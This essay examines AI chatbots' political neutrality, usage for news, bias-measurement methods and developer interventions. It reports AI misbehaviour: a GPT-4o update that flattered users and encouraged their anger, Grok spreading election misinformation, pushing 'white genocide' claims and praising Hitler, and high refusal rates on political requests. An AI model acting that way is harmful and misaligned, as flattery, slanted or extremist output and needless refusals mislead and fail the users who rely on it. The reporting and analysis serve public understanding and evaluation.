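# AI Chatbots as Societal Actors: Neutrality, Influence on Public Discourse and Accountability

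## How a chatbot produces an answer, and how many people ask it about public affairs

An AI chatbot is a product that uses a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, to answer in conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. Americans use chatbots mostly for searching and work, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but people also ask them about elections, wars, taxes and history.

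Like any tool, a chatbot does nothing until someone uses it. But its answer contains facts, sources and words that the user did not choose, much as a newspaper contains what its editors selected. This combination is why people disagree about whether a chatbot can be neutral and who should be responsible for its answers.

### One question, from training to answer

Suppose that a city council will soon vote on limiting rent increases, and a resident types: "Should our city cap rents?"

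Much of what shapes the answer happens months earlier, in pre-training. The developer (the company that builds the model) gathers a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents and runs the model over it. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the collection holds many economics textbooks that blame rent ceilings for shortages, and few pamphlets from tenants' unions, the model becomes more likely to produce sentences like those in the textbooks, even though nobody writes down a position on rents at this stage. The developer picks the collection and can filter or reweight it. The people who wrote the documents also influenced the result,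 mostly without knowing it. The resident sees none of this, and developers seldom publish a full list of the documents they used.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the resident's question, it might produce more questions, because many web pages list questions together. Post-training trains it to answer. Staff or contractors write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of drafts. One draft on rents might open with the finding that rent caps discourage building, while another might present the tenants' case alongside the landlords'. If raters keep preferring the second kind, training makes the model more likely to produce it, including on subjects no rater reviewed. Some developers also write principles in a document they call a "constitution" or "model spec", and train the model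 towards answers that fit them. The resident cannot see the ratings, but she can read the principles if the developer has published them. However, an instruction to be balanced does not specify what a balanced answer about rents contains.

When she presses enter, the model receives her question preceded by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot about tone, tools and sometimes contested subjects. That company may not be the model's developer. A property website, for example, could build a chatbot on another company's model and instruct it to avoid housing policy. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and affects every conversation from then on, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive. A few companies publish their system prompts, but users usually can't see them.

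The rest of the input comes from the resident and includes her wording, her language, her earlier messages and any notes about her that the chatbot has stored from past conversations. It affects the answer more than she may think. "How do we stop landlords gouging tenants?" will probably get a different answer from "Should our city cap rents?"

The pre-training documents stop at some date, so the model has no information about a council agenda written afterwards. Retrieval supplies newer information. Typically the model generates a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds passages from some of them to the input. Several parties can influence the result. The company chooses the search engine and can favour or bar sites, publishers can block the company's crawlers, and both the landlords' association and the tenants' union can write pages hoping a search will find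 them. Users can inspect more at this stage than at any other because many chatbots show links, but the links do not show which pages the search returned and the answer left out.

Most companies also run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message, the draft answer or both. A plain question about rent caps would rarely trigger a filter, but "Which candidate for mayor should I vote for if I want lower rents?" might. The resident would then get a refusal or a link to the election office. She would not see any draft it replaced, and she could not tell whether a filter produced the refusal or post-training had made the model likely to decline.

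The answer also depends partly on chance. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so two people who ask the same question may see the arguments in a different order or a different study mentioned first.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, trace a chatbot's character to much the same series of choices, and add the decision about what to display. They point out that companies keep the tuning out of users' sight. One consequence is that users cannot tell from an answer what shaped it. If the resident reads that rent caps reduce construction, the sentence may come from the balance of the pre-training documents, the raters' preferences, a line in the system prompt or the page that happened to rank first. She would need the company's records to find out which, and even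 those might not be enough to explain a single answer.

### Where people meet the answers

The same model can reach people in different settings. In a private conversation, the user can object, ask for sources or ask for the other side's case, but nobody else is there to notice a mistake.

People who search Google or Bing may find an AI-generated summary above the links without having asked for one. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes. Some 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though Eddy notes that part of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. These figures cover searches of every kind. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google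 disables its AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially breaking stories, but leaves them on for more contextual searches. A search for the result of tonight's council vote would therefore probably bring up news articles, while a search for "do rent caps work" could well bring up a summary.

People who ask a chatbot for help with writing have often picked a side already. The resident asks for a letter to the council in favour of the cap, and the chatbot supplies the arguments, their order and the tone. She sends the letter under her own name, and the councillor who reads it may not know that a chatbot helped write it.

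Chatbots are most like newspapers when they reply publicly on a social network. On X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok under somebody else's post and ask whether the post is true, and everyone who opens the thread can read the reply. Most of those readers didn't ask Grok anything, and some may never have opened a chatbot, so surveys of chatbot use could miss them.

### How many people ask

A very large number of people use chatbots, but only a small share treat them as a news source. By July 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users and received 18 billion messages a week, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026). If just one message in a hundred touched on public affairs, that would be 180 million a week.

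The broadest survey is the *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. It draws on a YouGov poll of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Among the youngest respondents, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was also higher among the heaviest news consumers (18%) than among people who look at the news once a day (7%), so at present chatbots mostly supplement other sources for people who already follow the news closely.

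The newest US figures come from *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), which draws on the same August 2026 Pew survey as the search figures. The share varies widely with the measure used: 35% of adults get news from chatbots at least rarely, 15% at least sometimes (up from 9% in 2025), and 3% often, while 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026). Search may therefore show generated text about public affairs to more people than chatbots do.

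How many Americans use chatbots for news is more certain than whether that number is rising. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that the *Digital News Report* showed no rise in the UK or the US, whereas Pew found a clear increase in the US. Both can be right, because the Reuters Institute counts weekly use and published its report in June, while Pew asked people in late August how often they get news from chatbots.

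American estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics vary widely, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves some 44% who do so at least occasionally. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that when Pew asked 5,273 adults a few weeks later whether they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, only 8% said yes. Because the AP-NORC question also counted plans, its figure is the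 better guide to how many people were open to using AI this way, while Pew's is the better guide to how many were doing so in mid-October.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's report on the Pew survey, breaks down how the 427 respondents behind that 8% used chatbots. It found that 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. With so few respondents, the margin of error on these shares is nearly six points. Chatbots also ranked low among the sources that voters expected to use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a Change Research poll from May in which 15% said they were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 53% for social media. The pollster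 recruited through online advertisements and text messages, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

Surveys depend on respondents' memory and candour. Zu instead analysed 4.30 million actual conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections: one from free ChatGPT services whose users had agreed to the release of their chats, one from a site for comparing models, and one of chats that people had made public through share links. Two language models labelled the users' messages, and Zu checked the labels against 3,000 that humans had coded. Political content appeared in 3.9% of conversations. Zu counts help with a benefits form or a complaint to an agency as political, and the labelling tended to include too much, so talk about parties and elections is rarer than the figure suggests. Users of these services are also not representative of chatbot users in general.

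The collections reveal more about what people want. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or explanation, 13.0% for help with writing and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% stated or argued an opinion. Having an audience seems to matter. In the shared chats, 25.0% of political messages gave an opinion, and politics appeared in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 3.3% in the ChatGPT collection. Some of that gap would arise even if nobody wrote differently, because people share the chats they think are worth showing. Events also matter. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated, heated and extreme. Zu found no such shift among users elsewhere.

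People often use chatbots to check other sources. Across 45 markets, a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute, and 24% of the American adults in the Verasight poll use chatbots to fact-check things they have seen or heard. But only one US adult in five thinks it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), and Haner reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, which is a little under half of the 9% who use chatbots for news.

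## What neutrality can mean for a chatbot

People who call a chatbot neutral, or complain that it isn't, can mean different things. Some mean that it serves any purpose equally well, as a pen does. Others mean that it passes on other people's words unchanged, as a telephone line does. Neutrality can also mean that the chatbot takes no side in what it writes, or that it helps users equally well whichever side they are on.

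Four requests show how much these senses differ. One user asks who won an election. The loser alleges fraud, but officials have certified the count and courts have dismissed his challenges. A second user asks whether humans are warming the climate, a settled fact that many politicians in one party reject. A third asks whether abortion should be legal, and a fourth, a campaign volunteer, asks for a speech.

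### Four senses and four requests

The idea of a neutral instrument fits the volunteer's request best. Such a chatbot would write a speech for any candidate, and would just as readily write a leaflet repeating the fraud allegation, an article denying that humans warm the climate, or a sermon on either side of abortion. Developers don't want to go that far. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of 300 election requests that break the company's rules and 300 that don't. The model refused nearly all of the forbidden requests and none of the permitted ones. When a tester asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling places, the model engaged with the scene but left out the call script, which would have worked just as well in a real call.

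The instrument sense also helps little with the other three requests when the user only wants an answer, because the user's purpose doesn't determine what the answer should be.

Hardly any chatbot answer is neutral in the way a conduit is, because a conduit passes on content that already exists. A chatbot could come close on the election by copying the certified totals and the loser's statement, and on the climate by copying a paragraph from a scientific assessment, but it would still choose and order the passages. On abortion it would have thousands of texts to choose from. The speech doesn't exist until the chatbot writes it, and even a summary or translation changes the original text.

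*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit that used language models to judge articles from the two encyclopedias, has a usable definition of text that takes no side. A neutral article presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, separates facts from opinions and avoids exaggerating fringe views. It doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. Its tone is even, and it doesn't try to persuade. This definition works fairly well for abortion, where a chatbot can set out the main positions and the reasons for each, though it will still have to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child".

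How a neutral chatbot should answer the election and climate questions depends on what "seriously contested" means. If it means that many people deny a claim, the chatbot can't say who won. If it means only that the evidence leaves real doubt, the chatbot can name the winner and add that the loser disagrees. The evidence is the better test, because otherwise a party could make any fact contested by denying it often enough. On an election night with a recount still to come, the neutral answer is that nobody knows yet. A speech that took no side would be useless to the volunteer.

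Judging whether a chatbot is even-handed requires comparing at least two of its answers. It treats a campaign volunteer even-handedly if it would write an equally good speech for a volunteer from the rival campaign, and the same test applies to essays for and against legal abortion. If supporters of both candidates ask who won the election, it should name the same winner in the same tone, even though the answer will please only some of them. Even-handedness is harder on climate change. A chatbot can be equally courteous to a user who wants evidence that humans are warming the climate and one who wants evidence that humans aren't, but it can't give both equally strong evidence without hiding some or making some up.

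The better standard is therefore even-handedness when a user asks a chatbot to argue a case, and taking no side for open questions about values. Both standards still require judging which questions are open.

### Can a technology be neutral at all?

Philosophers debated whether technology is neutral long before chatbots existed. In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), Joseph Pitt argues that artefacts contain no values. Only people have values, he says, and they show them in what they do with things. He challenges his opponents to point to the value in an object, since anyone who inspects a bridge will find only its materials and structure. He adds that so many people with different aims contribute to a design that nobody could say whose values it contains.

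In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Langdon Winner drew on a biography of the planner Robert Moses and wrote that Moses built low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and Black people who depended on buses. Scholars have since disputed that story, but Winner's other examples don't depend on anyone intending harm. The mechanical tomato harvester was so expensive that it favoured large farms in California, and small growers and farm workers lost out. He also argued that some technologies require a particular political order, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

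In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies help shape the perceptions and choices behind people's actions, and he rejects the separation between neutral objects and human purposes. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and means the parents must decide about its life, whatever they thought about abortion beforehand.

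Pitt's premise that only people hold values can stand for a system that composes sentences, since a model can produce slanted text without holding any value. His challenge to locate the value is much weaker for a chatbot's text than for a bridge, because anyone can read "Rent control is a failed policy" and find the judgement in it. His point about many contributors explains why it is hard to say whose judgement it is, but the sentence is still slanted.

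Winner's harvester example fits chatbots better than his overpasses do, because an unbalanced set of training documents can tilt answers without anyone planning it. His atomic bomb example fits worst, because companies, governments and individuals can all run language models, which therefore don't seem to require a particular political order. Verbeek's premise applies whenever an answer sets out the options a reader considers, but experiments are needed to measure how much this changes anyone's mind.

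In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta makes a current version of the case against neutrality. After Grok began inserting South African politics into replies about kittens and baseball salaries, she wrote that AI systems are "never neutral tools" because they rest on choices about what to emphasise. Pitt could accept that and reply that the choices belong to people at the company. I think that reply is right, but it does little for a company that calls its chatbot a mere tool to attribute its content to the user.

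### An ideal that nobody can reach

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no chatbot can be fully neutral about politics, where neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility, which some viewpoints reject. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, held by moderates, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The paper also identifies technical obstacles. Training documents and raters have their own slants, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer by chance.

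The argument about silence is convincing, because if a user asks whether the fraud allegation is true and the chatbot declines to answer, the allegation goes unchallenged. The argument about confirmation shows only that nobody can be certain of neutrality, not that neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

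They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a chatbot as a whole, and the last to all available chatbots.

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users lose information, and refusing only one side is itself a bias |
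| Avoidance | The chatbot says something related but doesn't answer directly | It frustrates users, and a bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The chatbot labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
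| Uniform neutrality | The chatbot answers alike whoever asks | It ignores users' circumstances, and consistent answers can still be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors each user's leaning | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the chatbot's biases and their sources | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some viewpoints lack the money to compete |

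Some of these meanings conflict. A chatbot could satisfy reflective neutrality by telling each candidate's supporters that their own candidate had won, so the term "neutrality" barely fits. Pluralism can also go too far. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early model by today's standards, about universal human rights, it presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers, although they wanted direct answers.

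Nobody can reach perfect neutrality, but the ideal may still be good enough for ranking answers. An answer that gives three arguments for legal abortion and none against is less neutral than one that gives the best three for each side. Ranking is harder when answers differ in several ways at once. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for those cases, based on the approval of people who disagree with each other.

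Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. Stray and colleagues first discard any answer if another answer gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form a Pareto frontier. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest approval gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The researchers tested this with 200 Reddit questions on 20 American issues. They collected five models' default answers and had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side, plus a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. Then 7,434 Americans rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Averaged over the issues, the balanced answers scored 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side, while Grok's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.61. The balanced answers can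 be ranked above Grok's without deciding where the political centre lies, because both sides preferred them.

GPT's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. Liberals liked these slightly better than the balanced answers, so only someone who values equal approval would prefer the balanced ones. Claude's default answers scored 0.64 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals. This gap was wider than Grok's, so a test based only on the gap would rank Grok first, even though both sides liked Claude's answers more.

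Approval doesn't show whether an answer is true, and Stray and colleagues deliberately asked only about disputes over values, such as carbon taxes, and not about factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. People also don't always approve of balanced answers. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of the conservative one. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all.

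### Three ways to measure slant

The oldest method is to give chatbots the political quizzes that people take. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested seven chatbots in 2025 for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Five were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) and two came from conservative social networks (Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search). The researchers used the 62-question Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale, and Pew's 16-question Political Typology Quiz, which sorts them into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each question three times in fresh chats and kept the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

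The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left, as in earlier studies. Gemini refused throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. Arya scored as a "faith and flag conservative", but it changed its answer between repeats on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search scored on the left in both quizzes, even though it cited only a few outlets, all of them conservative.

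Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The quizzes cover different things, and Pew's has only 16 questions, so a few answers can change a chatbot's result a lot. At least one of the two results, and perhaps both, is a poor guide to how Grok answers political questions in general.

Quizzes also have deeper problems. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the zero point of a quiz is neutral. A quiz also forces a choice that users seldom ask for. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites research showing that chatbots often change position when they can answer freely, and a study in which models' abstract positions failed to predict their votes on actual referendums.

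Mirrored prompts come closer to ordinary use. The tester sends two requests on the same topic from opposing sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests include essays, analyses and funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to the accompanying *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

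Here is how that works with five pairs and invented probabilities.

| Paired requests (left / right) | Left answer better | Right answer better | Similarly helpful | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents / don't cap rents | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Keep abortion legal / ban it | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Admit more immigrants / fewer | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | No |
| Tighten gun laws / loosen them | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |
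| Abolish the death penalty / keep it | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 | Yes |

Three of the five pairs pass, so the score is 60%. The abortion pair barely passed but counts as much as the rent pair, and if the immigration pair had reached 0.51, the score would have been 80%. With 1,350 pairs, a single pair matters much less. Even with a larger sample, though, the score doesn't show which side the grader favoured. In all five pairs the grader was more likely to favour the left-leaning answer, but the score would still be 60% if the two failures had leaned opposite ways. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which adapts Anthropic's test, keeps some information about direction by subtracting one side's refusal and hedging scores from the other's.

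Two equally bad answers can also pass, which is why Anthropic reports refusals separately. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5, as an alternative grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. A chatbot that wrote an equally convincing case for both sides on climate change would also get full marks.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regarded the top four as about equal. It used its own model as the grader, which could have biased the scores, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample of answers, and two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's models. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but Gemini and GPT-5 without. In the September 2026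 system card, which covers Anthropic's own models without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%. Because these scores are close to 100%, the test can't show much further progress.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measured bias with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A grading model checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry questions produced more bias than calm ones, and angry liberal questions had the largest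 effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers showed any political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and code. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, that rate would allow up to 1.8 million biased answers a week. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slanted choice of sources. Brookings notes that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

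The remaining method is to ask people. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Using raters from both parties avoids the circularity of one model grading another, and it shows companies how users perceive their models. But people can't notice that an answer left out an argument unless they already know the argument, and they may mistake a plain statement about the climate for partisanship. They might also see no slant in a refusal, even though it helps nobody. Asking about parties also misses disputes that don't follow party lines. Stray and colleagues found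 that Americans' positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall.

### How models stood in 2026

American evidence still suggests that most models lean left. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick all appealed more to liberals than to conservatives, and GPT's lean was the strongest. Grok 4.1 had almost no lean on average because its leanings on different issues cancelled out, with liberals preferring its answers on abortion and conservatives preferring its answers on deportation. Conservatives also liked most models' answers on school vouchers and hate speech more than liberals did, so a single label such as "liberal" hides how much a model's lean varies by issue.

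In June 2026, Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026) reported on a Washington Post test in which most chatbots mainly presented arguments associated with the left, and ChatGPT did so in 80% of its answers. The same month, Vivek's *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (2026) reported on a comparison of six chatbots, some of which had much clearer partisan slants than others.

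Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports, by contrast, that the texts in a large Swedish audit favoured no single party and usually fell near the middle of Swedish politics. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and compared some 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender.

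GPT had the strongest lean in one study and was very balanced in the other, but these findings can both be correct. The middle of Swedish politics may well lie to the left of the middle of American politics, so a text can be balanced by Swedish standards and still annoy American conservatives. Language may also matter, since *Clash of Languages* found that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Grok 4's score of 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test is also compatible with a slant in what later versions write when the user hasn't chosen a side, because the test measures whether a model will argue either side equally well when a user asks.

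Vasilyev's audit, from September and October 2026, shows how hard a baseline can be to find. Twice a day for 30 days, he asked five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. The average was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order, and two configurations gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time.

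Readers will see slant or accuracy here depending on whether they think the second Trump administration has governed well or badly. Agreement between chatbots can't show which view is right, because models trained on similar documents could share the same error. Claude also helped choose the 40 actions. The audit does establish that the chatbots take a consistent side when a user insists on a verdict.

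It also shows that such results can go out of date within weeks. Vasilyev identified three changes to the services during the month that shifted the scores but were barely visible, if at all, in the interface. For example, on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both configurations of Opus 5 scored as markedly more neutral than usual.

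## How developers' choices shape the answers

Vasilyev could tell that companies had altered their services during his month of testing, but not why. A developer can change a chatbot's answers through its training data, the people who rate its answers, its written principles, its system prompt, the topics it refuses and how readily it agrees with users.

A slant in a chatbot's answers is intended if the developer made a change to produce it. It is a foreseen side effect if the developer made the change for another reason but expected the slant to result. It is an accident if the developer neither wanted nor expected it. Evidence of which one happened has to come from the company's records, its statements and the timing of its changes, because the wording of an answer doesn't reveal it.

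### Six places to intervene

The choice of training data is the hardest for outsiders to check. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI, the company he founded to build Grok, had partly trained Grok on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's models lean left, some of that lean could have passed into Grok. To counter it, xAI would have to retrain the model or try to outweigh the old training with new training.

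The choice of raters is almost as well hidden. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had warned its "tutors", the staff who write and rate answers, in internal documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Outsiders learned of this only because workers talked to a reporter. Ratings take effect slowly, through further training, and a developer can reverse their effect only by collecting new ratings and training again.

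Written principles are much easier to see, and anyone can compare an old version with a new one. But a company can edit a document without changing the model. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, after critics had called earlier versions of ChatGPT biased and overcautious. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* highlighted the revision's support for intellectual freedom. Around the same time, OpenAI removed the words "politically unbiased" from a separate policy document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, though a spokesperson said objectivity was still a core aim.

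A company can undo an edit to its system prompt as quickly as it made it. If the company doesn't publish the prompt, users learn of the edit only when someone gets the chatbot to print it. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few large AI companies that published their prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Most of the best-documented edits of this kind were made to Grok and are described below.

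Users can easily notice when a chatbot refuses to answer them. In August 2024, five US states wrote to Elon Musk about election misinformation from Grok, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). Grok had wrongly stated that the Democrats could no longer replace Joe Biden because the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Later that month, xAI made Grok direct users who asked about elections to Vote.gov, an official website. Refusal rates vary widely between companies' models. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, which tested requests for voting advice, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 6.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%.

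Developers' training choices affect how agreeable a chatbot is, and one that flatters everyone will tell a socialist and a nationalist that each of them is right. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt before the release that something was off.

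OpenAI's political-bias test, published that October, penalises answers that amplify a user's political emotions. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argues that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that the test mostly measures behaviour of this kind, which has little to do with whether an answer is true. The objection is fair, but agreeing with whatever a user believes is still a fault in a chatbot that people consult about politics.

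### Grok from 2023 to late 2026

Musk marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but soon after subscribers got access in December 2023, they found that it gave progressive answers about climate change and transgender identity. The researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass test, which placed it slightly further left than ChatGPT. Musk promised to act immediately to bring it closer to neutral.

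In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In a post he later deleted, he added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Willison (2025) preserved a copy of the post.

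Three months later, in the early hours of 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that somebody had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI restored the old prompt, promised tighter checks and started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for code.

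According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI disclosed neither the text of the change nor who had made it. Some of Grok's replies described an instruction to treat "white genocide" as real, but models often make up such details. Musk had promoted the same claim, and a month earlier Grok had answered that no trustworthy source supported it. That is a reason to ask who wanted the change, but it doesn't identify anyone. A few days later, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) appeared, xAI hadn't said whether the two incidents were connected.

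In June a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. PolitiFact recounts that two new lines appeared in the published prompt that weekend. One was an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Fortune (2025) reported that the other was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

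On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Musk first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update restored old instructions, including ones telling Grok not to be afraid to offend the politically correct and to mirror the tone of users' posts, so extremist posts in a thread could set the tone of its reply. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

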